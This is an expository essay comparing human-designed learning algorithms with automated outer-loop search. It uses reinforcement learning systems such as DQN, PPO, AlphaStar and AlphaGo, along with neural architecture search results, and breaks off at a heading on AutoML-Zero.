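# Human-designed learning algorithms or outer-loop search: what drives progress in machine learning

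## Two nested loops: learning, and searching over ways to learn

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program acquires a skill from data or from practice, without a programmer spelling the skill out. What the programmer writes is a learning algorithm: a procedure that starts from a system with no skill and alters it, over many small steps, until it performs well. Learning algorithms have to come from somewhere too. So far people have invented most of them, through theory, guesswork and a good deal of trial and error. A computer can take over part of that work by trying out many learning algorithms and keeping the ones that do best, and researchers disagree about how far this will go. One forecast, which the computer scientist Jeff Clune put forward in 2019, has automated search displacing human design, much as evolution produced brains without a designer. Steven Byrnes (2021),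 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued that people would go on designing the algorithms and would leave only some adjustable values to search. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people across most intellectual work.)

To judge whether human-designed learning algorithms or outer-loop search drives progress, one has to know which parts of a given system people designed and which parts a search found. An arcade game is enough to show the difference.

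### An agent that learns Ms. Pac-Man

In the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, earns points by eating pellets, and loses a life by touching a ghost. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as one of the hard games in the standard Atari collection and reports a human baseline of 15,693 points, compared with 6,673 for the best earlier learning system under the same starting conditions.

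A program that plays the game needs a policy, a function that takes in the pixels on the screen and returns a joystick move. Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards, here the points, and in its "deep" form the policy is a neural network: a long chain of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on a large set of numbers, the parameters. At the start the parameters are random, and so is the play. The learning rule is the procedure that changes them. Most such rules have the form

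θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss, a single number that is high when the agent does badly. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule steps the opposite way, and the learning rate α scales the step. Much of the difficulty sits in L. The game supplies only points, and the rule needs some way of deciding which of several thousand earlier moves deserve credit for them.

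The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a crude way of doing this, taken from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's account of an agent that learns the table-tennis game Pong. If the agent plays 100 games of 200 moves each and wins 12, the rule makes all 2,400 moves from the won games a little more likely and all 17,600 moves from the lost games a little less likely, including the good returns in those lost games. Over thousands of games these mistakes average out, because good returns occur somewhat more often in games the agent wins. After about 800 updates, over three nights on a laptop, Karpathy's agent played slightly better than the game's built-in opponent.

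One complete run of this kind, from random parameters to a trained policy, is an inner loop. The learning rule stays fixed during the run. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, compares the arrangement to a leader and a follower, because training follows a strategy it cannot change. A person or a program must therefore choose that strategy beforehand. For DQN (deep Q-network), the Atari-playing algorithm that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) gives a learning rate of 0.00025 and a minibatch size of 32, which is the number of stored moments of play from which the rule computes each change. DQN also keeps a second, frozen copy of the network as a reference for training the first, and refreshes it every 10,000 steps. Values like these are called hyperparameters. They can't be read off from a game such as Ms. Pac-Man,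 so researchers usually find good ones by training several agents with different values and comparing their scores.

An outer loop is a process that observes many inner loops and changes the learning algorithm according to how well they did. A research group that trains an agent, studies the results and rewrites its code is running one. Every learning algorithm improved by experiment has had an outer loop, so the dispute is over who or what runs it. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls the manual version cumbersome, limited by human intuition and rarely a source of breakthroughs. In the automated version, called outer-loop search, people design the search instead of the learning algorithm.

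The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the nesting as one optimisation inside another. Slightly rearranged, it reads

ω* = arg min over ω of L_test( θ*(ω) ), where θ*(ω) = arg min over θ of L_train( θ; ω )

Here ω stands for whatever the outer loop may change, and "arg min" for the choice that makes the loss smallest. In the right-hand part, training a model under a fixed ω produces θ*(ω). The outer loop measures that model on data held back from training, then repeats the process for other values of ω. The value whose models do best is ω*. Testing each ω takes a whole training run, or at least enough of one to tell good from bad. The comparison should also cover a set of tasks, because an ω that does best on the tasks used in the search may fail on new ones. For example, a learning rule selected only on Ms. Pac-Man might not work on other games. *Meta-Learning in Neural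 Networks* calls this problem meta-overfitting.

How the outer loop improves ω depends on what the inner loop returns. If the inner loop returns only a final score, the outer loop must treat training as a black box and proceed by trial and selection. If it also returns gradients, the outer loop can compute a meta-gradient, the direction in which a small change to the learning rule would improve the agent's later performance. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022), a survey of such methods, notes that a gradient-based outer loop cannot be paired with a black-box inner loop, because the inner loop provides no gradients.

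The word "evolutionary" causes some confusion here because it describes how a search picks its candidates, not which loop the search is in. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* discusses a 2017 experiment by Salimans and colleagues in which thousands of slightly randomised networks played an Atari game and their scores determined the next average network. Evolution replaced the learning rule in the inner loop. This worked, but gradient-based rules needed only a third to a tenth as much play, and an even smaller fraction on harder problems.

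### From tuning to extreme search

Outer-loop searches differ most in how much they may change.

| What the search may change | In the Ms. Pac-Man agent | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, minibatch size, refresh interval | The network, the learning rule and all of the code |
| Architecture | Number and type of layers, connections between them | The learning rule and the list of permitted parts |
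| Loss or update rule | How points turn into changes of the parameters | The network, the games and the form a rule may take |
| Whole program | Any instruction in the training code | The programming language and the test that scores each program |

Real systems do not always fit in one row. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained in 2018 to play capture-the-flag in teams. Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from an internal reward for events such as taking a flag. After each set of matches, a second process replaced weak members of a population of 30 with mutated copies of strong ones, based only on who had won. The mutations changed hyperparameters, as in the top row, but also the internal rewards, which are part of what the agent was learning to pursue.

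Further down the table, the search covers the learning rule itself. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) set out to automate the discovery of update rules, which researchers had until then worked out by hand over many years. They called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as the value function, which estimates future reward. In a later system by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a second neural network replaces the hand-written loss. This network starts with random parameters, which make it useless as a learning rule, and meta-gradients from a large population of agents gradually improve it.

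Even the system in the table's last row depended on some human involvement. Joel Lehman (2025), in a commentary for *Nature*, pointed out that the main conceptual advance in the 2025 system was a new way of expressing a reinforcement learning rule. The researchers had built a search space wide enough to contain novel rules and smooth enough to search effectively. A radically different conception of reinforcement learning lay outside that space, and Lehman judged that including it would take new human insight.

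Outer-loop search counts as "extreme" if it passes a test that Byrnes offers under the label "Outer As Lead Designer": the automated process must do so much of the real design work that people looking at the finished algorithm cannot tell how it learns. His example is a system that contains a reinforcement learner with tree search (the exploration of branching sequences of future moves), although nobody put either there or knows that they are present. Adjusting the learning rate or the number of layers in a program that people wrote and understand falls well short of this. Byrnes counts the levels from lower down than this section does, so his "outer algorithm" can be plain training, with the trained model as the "inner" one. The test applies unchanged when the thing being built is itself a learning algorithm.

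The test combines two conditions, one about who did the designing and the other about whether people understand the result. These usually go together, but they don't have to. A search could find a very short formula that works for reasons nobody can explain, or a long program that researchers understand within a month. A search should count as extreme only if it did most of the design work and people did not know in advance how the result would learn. It should not matter whether they work it out afterwards.

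### What "driven by" could mean

Suppose a team publishes an agent that beats all earlier ones at Ms. Pac-Man. The team wrote the code, and a search set the hyperparameters. Saying that search drove the advance could mean that the search supplied most of the information in the design, that it used most of the compute, or that most of the improvement would disappear without it. Some of these claims can be true and others false for the same agent.

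A search that picks one of N alternatives contributes at most log₂ N bits of information to the design, so a choice between two contributes at most one bit and a choice among eight at most three. Ten hyperparameters with eight candidate values each have 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion, so a search over them can contribute at most 30 bits. A random search that trains agents on only 1,000 of the combinations and keeps the best has in effect chosen among 1,000, which is just under 10 bits, and the rest of the design was set by chance.

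The human contribution is harder to count, but a rough estimate is enough. If the training program has 2,000 lines and each line carries ten bits, a deliberately low figure, then people contributed 20,000 bits and the search contributed at most 0.15 per cent of the total. The search's share of the compute is much larger. If each of the 1,000 trial runs is as long as the final run, the search uses 99.9 per cent of the compute. If each trial is only a hundredth as long, the search still uses about 91 per cent.

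Bits measure how much was chosen, but not how much the choice mattered. A single bit can be the difference between a learning rate at which the agent learns and one at which its score stays at the minimum, while thousands of bits in the program specify variable names and the sequence of lines that could go in any order.

The share of the gain seems to be the most important measure, but it is also the hardest to pin down, because contributions interact. Suppose the old agent scores 2,000 points. Tuning alone raises its score to 6,000. A new architecture alone raises it to only 2,500, because the old settings suit it badly, but the two together raise it to 12,000. Tuning accounts for 4,000 of the 10,000 points gained if we count it first, and 9,500 if we count it last. Both figures are correct, so reporting only one of them affects, perhaps unintentionally, how much credit tuning gets.

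Byrnes's test for a lead designer depends mainly on information. A laboratory deciding how to use its next thousand processors has more reason to ask about the gain, and about what else the same compute could achieve. Evidence on one of these measures is therefore not automatically evidence on another.

### Two analogies from biology

Both sides of the dispute compare machine learning to the brain, but they draw the comparison differently. In the evolutionary analogy, natural selection is the outer loop and the brain is its product. Lehman describes a slow process that, over billions of years, shaped the fast one by which a person learns within a lifetime. Once the fast process exists, it runs without the slow one. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* says that evolution plays no role at "runtime". Anyone who takes this as a model for engineering will expect an automated search,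 rather than a human designer, to discover how the machine learns.

Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code for training and running the Pac-Man agent, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's thought and behaviour to the trained agent. Evolution has no counterpart in this scheme because engineers write the software instead.

Biology offers some support for treating the genome as a compact set of instructions. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, note that a genome holds orders of magnitude less information than a list of the connections in an arbitrary brain circuit would require. It must therefore carry rules for building circuits, just as a training program is far smaller than the parameters it produces. But these rules need not resemble anything a programmer would write. Mitchell and Cheney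 (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, propose that the genome works like a neural network whose weights evolution has set, holding a compressed description that development unpacks into an organism. If they are right, the genome sits between the designer and the learner, as human-written code does, but its contents look more like the product of an extreme search.

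## How reinforcement learning systems were built, 2013 to 2020

Between 2013 and 2020, DeepMind and OpenAI made deep reinforcement learning famous with programs that played Atari games, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. People designed nearly every part of the learning algorithms behind these programs, often by combining ideas that were decades old. Automated search set some numerical values, and in a few cases those values made the finished program considerably stronger.

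### DQN

DQN first appeared in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013). Its network takes in the last four screens and returns one number for each possible joystick move. That number, Q(s, a; θ), estimates the future points the agent will collect if it makes move a in situation s. To improve the estimates, the algorithm computes a target

y = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ_old)

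and minimises the loss

L(θ) = E[ ( y − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

Here r is the immediate reward for the move, s′ is the situation it led to, and a′ is any move available there. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. θ_old is an earlier set of parameters, which the algorithm holds fixed while it adjusts θ. E is an average over stored moments of play. If the move ended the game, the target is just r.

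Suppose the network estimates a move's value at 5, the move earns 1 point, and the best follow-up has an estimated value of 6. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the rule raises the estimate slightly. The gap of 1.4 is called a temporal-difference error because it is the difference between estimates made at two successive moments. Over millions of such corrections, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the points those moves help earn later.

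Little of this was new in 2013. Q-learning, the rule that uses this target, dates from around 1990, and the convolutional network came from image recognition. Experience replay, which stores past play and trains on random samples of it, comes from a 1993 thesis. Mnih and colleagues combined them into a system that learned stably from raw pixels. They needed replay because consecutive frames are so alike that training on them in order can trap the network in a feedback loop.

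Besides the minibatch size, the hyperparameters included a memory of one million frames and a probability of making a random move that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Mnih and colleagues describe no automated search for these values and say little about how they chose them. They report using the same values for all seven games, with one exception. The agent normally chose a move every fourth frame, but at that interval it couldn't see the blinking lasers in Space Invaders, so the researchers changed the interval to three. They also cropped the screen to a square because their graphics software accepted only square images. Both changes are ordinary examples of a manual outer loop, in which people notice a problem and fix it.

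The same paper compares DQN with HyperNEAT, an evolutionary method that evolved a separate game-playing network for each game. DQN's best episode beat HyperNEAT's on all seven games except Space Invaders, even though the stronger version of HyperNEAT used a hand-made object detector. However, HyperNEAT searched for policies, not learning algorithms.

### PPO and OpenAI Five

DQN learns the values of moves and picks the best one. Policy-gradient methods, such as the one behind Karpathy's Pong agent, adjust the probabilities of moves directly. A single oversized update can wreck such a policy, and the danger grows if the algorithm reuses one batch of play for several updates. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), put a hard limit on how far each update could move the policy, but it was complicated to implement. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski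 and colleagues (2017) replaced the limit with a change to the objective that takes a few lines of code:

L(θ) = E[ min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ) ]

The ratio ρ is the probability the new policy gives a move, divided by the probability under the policy that played it. The advantage  estimates how much better the move was than the policy's usual play in that situation. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), maximises L.

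If ε = 0.2 and the old policy chose a move with advantage 2 half the time, raising the move's probability to 0.6 makes ρ = 1.2 and the term 2.4. Raising it to 0.7 would give 2.8 without clipping, but clipping keeps the term at 2.4, so there is no gain from going above 0.6. If the probability mistakenly falls to 0.35, the unclipped value is 1.4 and the clipped value is 1.6. The term is the smaller of the two, 1.4, so clipping doesn't weaken the incentive to correct the mistake.

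The team chose this version after testing eleven: one with no restraint on change, three that clipped it at different values of ε, and seven that penalised it. Each ran 21 times, with three random starts on each of seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best penalty 0.74, and the unrestrained version −0.39. People had written all eleven versions, and choosing one of them supplied about 3.5 bits of information (log₂ 11).

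PPO was still a reference point in 2026, when *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* presented the clipped objective as the background to its own proposal. PPO's best-known early use was in OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, which beat a professional team and 99.4 per cent of its online opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that OpenAI trained these agents with a scaled-up PPO on handcrafted rewards and hard-coded some parts of their play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), credits named people with the training system, the first experiments on larger batches and the tests of individual components. Much of the work therefore went into running a published learning rule at a far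 larger scale.

### AlphaStar, part by part

DeepMind's AlphaStar has many more parts. It plays StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy and can command hundreds of units in real time, while much of the enemy's activity is hidden. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

The team first trained a network to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games, then refined it on 16,000 wins by stronger players. This imitation alone put the network above 84 per cent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning started from this network, with a penalty for straying too far from it and, in some games, extra rewards for following a build order taken from a human game. The researchers chose by hand what those build orders should record.

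An action in StarCraft can involve any subset of a player's units, and the number of units keeps changing. A pointer network can handle this because it selects entries from its own input list, whereas an ordinary output layer has a fixed set of options. Vinyals and two co-authors had introduced pointer networks in 2015. The team also used self-attention, published in 2017, to relate units to one another, and a long short-term memory network, published in 1997, to retain information from earlier in the game.

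The learning rule has three main components. One of them, TD(λ), which Richard Sutton published in 1988, trains the estimate of who will win. DQN's target combines the reward from one step with an estimate of later rewards. TD(λ) averages targets that use rewards from one, two, three or more steps before adding an estimate, and each extra step multiplies a target's weight by λ, a number between 0 and 1.

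V-trace, from 2018, corrects for learning from games played by older versions of a policy, as AlphaStar partly did. It weights each policy update by the ratio of a move's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and caps the ratio so that no single move dominates. The AlphaStar team found that such corrections worked poorly with StarCraft's enormous set of actions, because different actions often have the same effect, so they used V-trace for the policy and left the value estimates uncorrected.

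UPGO, the upgoing policy update, was their own invention. It changes the policy's parameters in the direction

ρ_t ( G_t − V(s_t) ) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where V is the estimated value of the situation, ρ_t the capped ratio, and G_t a return computed by the rule

G_t = r_t + G_{t+1}, if the next action was at least as good as expected;
G_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}), otherwise.

G is based on what actually happened for as long as play goes well, and switches to the estimate at the first poor action. A clever attack therefore keeps its credit even if the agent's mistakes lose the game ten minutes later.

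The last part is the league, which chooses opponents. An agent that trains only against its latest self can learn to beat one strategy, then another, and then forget how to beat the first. The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine "exploiters". Three exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The league regularly froze copies of all twelve agents and added them as opponents, nearly 900 in total. When a main agent played against past players, it met each one with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is its chance of beating that player. If p = 2, an opponent it beats half the time is 25 times as likely to come up as one it beats nine times in ten.

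DeepMind measured how much several of these parts contributed, using one map and one match-up. The ratings below are Elo ratings, and the win rates are averages against a fixed set of opponents.

| Part | Origin | Result in the simplified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Recorded games | Rating of 149 without it, 1,540 with every use of it |
| V-trace | 2018 | Win rate of 49% by itself |
| TD(λ) | 1988 | Raised the win rate to 73% |
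| UPGO | New | Raised it to 82% |
| Exploiters of main agents | New | Raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693 |
| Exploiters of the league | New | Raised it to 1,824 |

Byrnes claims in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people wrote every aspect of AlphaStar's learning algorithm except, perhaps, the values of some adjustable parameters. The AlphaStar paper supports him, since each component in the table has either a citation to earlier work or an explanation of why the team devised it. His "perhaps" is also justified, because Vinyals and colleagues report choosing and tuning the architecture by its performance at imitation but don't say how much of the tuning was automated.

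### The settings of AlphaGo

*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail the automated tuning of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combined neural networks, trained in advance, with a tree search that explored possible continuations during a game. Chen, Huang and colleagues say they concentrated on the settings used during play because they already had dependable ways of tuning the networks.

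They first tried a grid, varying one setting at a time and playing 1,000 games for each value. A single value took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so six settings with five values each would have taken more than eight days. Bayesian optimisation needed far fewer games. It fits a statistical model that predicts the win rate of every untested combination, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The next combination θ to try is the one with the highest expected improvement,

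EI(θ) = E[ max( f(θ) − f*, 0 ) ]

where f(θ) is the uncertain win rate and f* usually the best result so far. Each trial was only 50 games, which leaves a standard error of about seven percentage points near an even score, but the model pools evidence across trials and can find good settings within a few hundred.

Two rounds of tuning the tree search before the Lee Sedol match raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned self from 50 per cent to 63.2 and 64.4 per cent respectively. Chen and colleagues give 66.5 per cent as their headline figure, but in their detailed results that number is for a formula for dividing thinking time among moves, compared with a fixed 30 seconds per move. All these figures come from AlphaGo playing itself, so they may overstate the benefit against a human. The gains were still substantial, and people had missed them. Many of the best values were far from the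 hand-tuned ones, and nobody could have found some of them by adjusting one or two settings at a time.

Search also influenced the design indirectly. One setting balanced the value network's estimate of a position against the results of fast simulated games played to the end. As the project went on, the optimiser kept shifting weight towards the network. It could not remove the simulated games itself, but its results gave the team a reason to, and later versions did not use them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, DeepMind also used Bayesian optimisation to set the hyperparameters of AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, and kept the same set for AlphaZero.

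This search probably specified only a small part of AlphaGo. Each tuning round covered between three and ten settings. With five distinguishable values per setting, as in the abandoned grid, ten settings allow 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, or log₂(5¹⁰) ≈ 23.2 bits. Chen and colleagues don't say how many rounds there were, but ten rounds of the largest size would come to 232 bits, just over 1 per cent of the earlier estimate of 20,000 bits for a short training program. Making the grid four times finer would add two bits per setting and raise the share to about 2 per cent. AlphaGo's real program was surely longer, which would lower the share.

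Even this overstates the role of search in learning, since most of the settings affected how AlphaGo played after training, not how it learned. The exception was a fast version of the program that generated training games, where tuning added 129 to 300 Elo points in four key versions.

### Population-based training

Bayesian optimisation works through trials in sequence, which is slow when every trial is a long training run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, found a way to tune hyperparameters while training is under way. It works as follows:

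1. Start a population of agents, between 10 and 80 in their reinforcement learning experiments, with random parameters and randomly chosen hyperparameters.
2. Train each agent by its ordinary learning rule and record its recent scores.
3. After one to ten million steps, compare each agent with the others. In one version, an agent in the bottom fifth copies both the parameters and the hyperparameters of a random agent from the top fifth.
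4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, at random.
5. Resume training from the copied parameters, and repeat until the run ends.

The procedure takes about as long as a single run, but it needs one machine per agent. It also finds a schedule for the hyperparameters, since they can change during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, a population of 80 agents scored 9,001 points, compared with 6,506 for a random search with the same number of agents. Across four Atari games, the average rose from 147 to 181 per cent of human performance. The gain on a set of small StarCraft II tasks was smaller, from 36 to 39 per cent.

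Some of this improvement came from copying parameters, which spread the gains of agents that happened to explore well. In tests on three-dimensional mazes, copying helped even when the hyperparameters were fixed, but the best results required both copying parameters and changing hyperparameters. On Atari, the search could change three numbers: the learning rate, a weight on randomness in play and a weight on an internal reward. People had written the network and the update rule, and population-based training did not change them, although other groups were beginning to search over the rule itself.

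### Was the league more than tuning?

Like population-based training, AlphaStar's league used many agents, copied them often and selected them by results. The opponents an agent faces make up most of its training data, and in the league these were hundreds of players whose strategies had emerged during training without anyone specifying them. Adjusting a learning rate has no comparable effect. If the way an algorithm gets its data is part of the algorithm, then the league was an automated outer loop that kept changing that part.

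The first version of the league left even more decisions to the training process. DeepMind's *AlphaStar*, published in January 2019, describes agents with individual objectives, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit, and these objectives could change during training. In the later version, which reached Grandmaster level, the types of agent differ only in whom they play, when the system saves a copy and how often it resets them. The researchers fixed those rules in advance. They set the main agents' schedule at 35 per cent self-play, 50 per cent games against past players and 15 per cent games against opponents that still gave them trouble, and they had exploiters join the league after winning more than 70 per cent of their games. So people seem to have taken back some of the decisions they had first left to training.

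The league also didn't change the learning rule. Agents learned by the same combination of TD(λ), V-trace and UPGO throughout the 44 days, though from harder games by the end. I would therefore place the league between tuning and algorithm design, as an automated curriculum that ran under rules people wrote and could read.

A smaller replication shows how much depended on those rules. *TStarBot-X* (2020) copied AlphaStar's league but generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. Its agents kept improving, but their strategies varied little, so the researchers designed three new techniques, including a modified league and a policy search guided by hand-written rules. A full-scale league might have produced more variety without these changes, but at the scale available to them, the researchers had to redesign the process.

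## The first large searches over architectures and learning rules, 2016 to 2021

While DeepMind and OpenAI were assembling their game-playing agents by hand, other researchers, many of them at Google Brain, used automated search for much more of the design. They began by searching for architectures, then moved on to whole training programs and the rules agents use to learn from rewards. Most of these searches produced designs slightly better than the hand-made ones chosen for comparison. A search deserves less credit the more alternatives people had ruled out before it started.

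### A network that writes networks

An image classifier is a stack of layers, and a short string can describe it. For each layer the string gives the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), the number of filters, and the earlier layers that feed into it. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network, the controller, to write such strings. Each string defined a "child" network, which trained for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The child's accuracy on held-out images, cubed, became the controller's reward, and the controller's parameters moved in the direction

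(1/m) Σ_k Σ_t ( R_k − b ) ∇ log P( a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1} )

Here a_t is the t-th choice in a string, and P is the probability the controller gave it. There are m children in a batch, R_k is the reward of the k-th, and b is a running average of earlier results. The rule makes choices that appear in better-than-average networks more likely. It is essentially the rule behind Karpathy's Pong agent, with layers in place of joystick moves. Cubing the accuracy spreads out the rewards of the best candidates, so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.

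Every reward required a training run that could take hours. Zoph and Le trained 800 child networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) until the controller had tried 12,800 architectures. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives the duration as three to four weeks, which works out to between 16,800 and 22,400 GPU-days.

Zoph and Le reported an error rate of 3.65 per cent, 0.09 percentage points lower than one version of DenseNet, a hand-designed network. People had contributed a good deal to this result. They fixed the type of layer, the training recipe and the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and after the search they tuned the learning rate and three other settings with a grid search. The network found by the architecture search had 7.1 million parameters and an error of 4.47 per cent, whereas a DenseNet of almost the same size had already reached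 4.10 per cent. Zoph and Le lowered the error to 3.65 per cent by adding 40 filters to every layer themselves. Another DenseNet had an error of 3.46 per cent, but they considered the comparison inexact because that network used a kind of layer they had left out.

Giving the controller more freedom did not help either. The error was 6.01 per cent when the controller also chose the stride (how far a filter moves at each step) and 5.50 per cent when people fixed the stride at 1.

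The search did better on language. It looked for a recurrent cell, the formula by which a network combines each new word with its memory of earlier ones. The search space held about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, and the controller tried 15,000. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which a model is undecided, so lower is better. When Zoph and Le put the cell into Google's translation system without further tuning, it improved the translations slightly. The controller also outperformed a random search that they ran for comparison.

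### Evolving a cell and a Transformer

Later searches used less compute by covering a smaller space. NASNet, another Google project, fixed the overall layout of the classifier and searched only for two small modules, called cells, that repeat throughout the network. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) searched the same space by evolution in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. To build a cell, the search repeats one step five times. It picks two inputs from earlier results, applies one of eight standard operations to each, and combines the two outputs. There are (2·3·4·5·6)² × 8¹⁰, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, possible cells of each type, all made of parts that experts had already found useful.

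The method starts with 100 random architectures. In each cycle it draws 25 from the population, copies the most accurate one, changes a connection or an operation in the copy, trains the result and adds it to the population. Then it removes the oldest member. Other versions remove a poor performer instead, but because training is noisy, an architecture that scored well once by luck could stay for the whole experiment and leave many descendants. When the oldest member is always removed, an architecture can persist only if it trains well repeatedly.

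In one experiment, Real and colleagues trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. They then chose a larger number of cells and filters for the best network, AmoebaNet-A, and retrained it on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 87 million parameters it classified 82.8 per cent correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent for the best hand-designed network in their comparison, which had 80 million. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A to 469 million parameters raised its accuracy to 83.9 per cent. This gain of 1.1 points was almost as large as the smaller version's 1.3-point lead over the best hand design. A related network, AmoebaNet-D, won a competition for the cheapest training on ImageNet. It was partly designed by hand, as the researchers extrapolated from the trend in the evolutionary search and optimised the result for speed.

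In *The Evolved Transformer*, So, Liang and Le (2019) tried to improve the Transformer in the same way. The Transformer, a network for language built around self-attention, was then two years old. They put it into the initial population, so evolution began from the human design, and they scored candidates on English-to-German translation. The search could change one cell in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and another in the decoder, which writes the translation. The search space held about 7.3 × 10¹¹⁵ models, so picking one could supply at most 385 bits of information about the design. Training every candidate fully would have taken too much compute, so a procedure called progressive dynamic hurdles gave each a short run and gave longer runs only to those doing well.

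The winner kept self-attention and added convolutions, the sliding filters used in image networks, near the bottom of the encoder and decoder. It scored 29.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.2 for a well-trained copy of the original Transformer. So and colleagues found a gain of 0.7 BLEU at 7 million parameters, a size suitable for phones. Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) reports that the design could also outperform the largest Transformer while using 37.6 per cent fewer parameters, and that the biggest gains came at the smaller sizes.

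*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the Evolved Transformer search at up to $150,000, using 200 of Google's TPU chips. It also presents a gradient-based alternative that cost about $1,250 a run and needed roughly 1/874 as many update steps, mainly because it didn't train each candidate from scratch. That method did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three runs out of four. Random sampling also came close. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* describes a hand-designed Transformer that contains many smaller ones, and the best of a random sample of these reached a BLEU score of 29.7. These figures give little support to the claim that a gain of half a point required an expensive evolutionary search.

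### How good random search turned out to be

By 2019 there were dozens of architecture search methods, and their inventors usually compared them with a weak form of random search. One group had tested a single random architecture, and another had tested only 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search more fairly in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They treated architecture search as ordinary hyperparameter tuning and gave random search about as much compute as DARTS, a leading gradient-based method, in the same search space.

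The random search had two versions. In the version with early stopping, every random architecture trains for one epoch (one pass through the data), the best quarter go on to four times as much training, and so on up to 300 epochs. This version evaluated more than 700 architectures on CIFAR-10. The version with weight sharing uses even less computation. It keeps one large set of parameters covering every possible architecture and, for each small batch of data, updates only the part that one randomly chosen architecture uses. It then scores thousands of random architectures with the shared parameters, without training any of them separately, and retrains the most promising from scratch.

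| Network | Source of the design | Search cost in GPU-days | Average error on CIFAR-10 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | People | – | 2.56% | 26.2 million |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% | 2.8 million |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% | 3.3 million |
| DARTS | Gradients | 5 | 2.76% | 3.3 million |
| Random, shared weights | Chance | 9.7 | 2.85% | 4.3 million |
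| Random, early stopping | Chance | 9 | 3.03% | 2.2 million |
| Earlier random baseline | Chance | 4 | 3.29% | 3.2 million |

DARTS beat random search with shared weights by 0.09 points, but the error from six independent runs of random search ranged from 2.85 to 3.00 per cent, so the lead is no larger than the variation between runs. On Penn Treebank, random search did slightly better, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7 for DARTS, although a second run of random search gave 56.5. A hand-designed network based on the 1997 long short-term memory cell beat both, at 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also examined twelve architecture search papers from leading conferences and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

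If architectures drawn at random from a search space are nearly as good as those found by a sophisticated method, most of their quality must come from the space. People had decided which operations a cell could contain, how many combinations it made, how to stack the cells and how to train the finished network. In one of the stronger settings on CIFAR-10, the random method scored 5,000 architectures, and choosing the best of them provides about 12 bits of information.

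The searches were still of some use. AmoebaNet-B matches Shake-Shake in the table with about a ninth of the parameters, which helps when computing resources are limited. Real and colleagues also compared methods under the same conditions in the NASNet space, with five runs each, and both evolution and reinforcement learning beat random search. They left open whether random search would catch up in a much longer run. Their result is compatible with guided search having only a small advantage, since it can win consistently but narrowly when nearly every candidate is good.

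### AutoML-Zero

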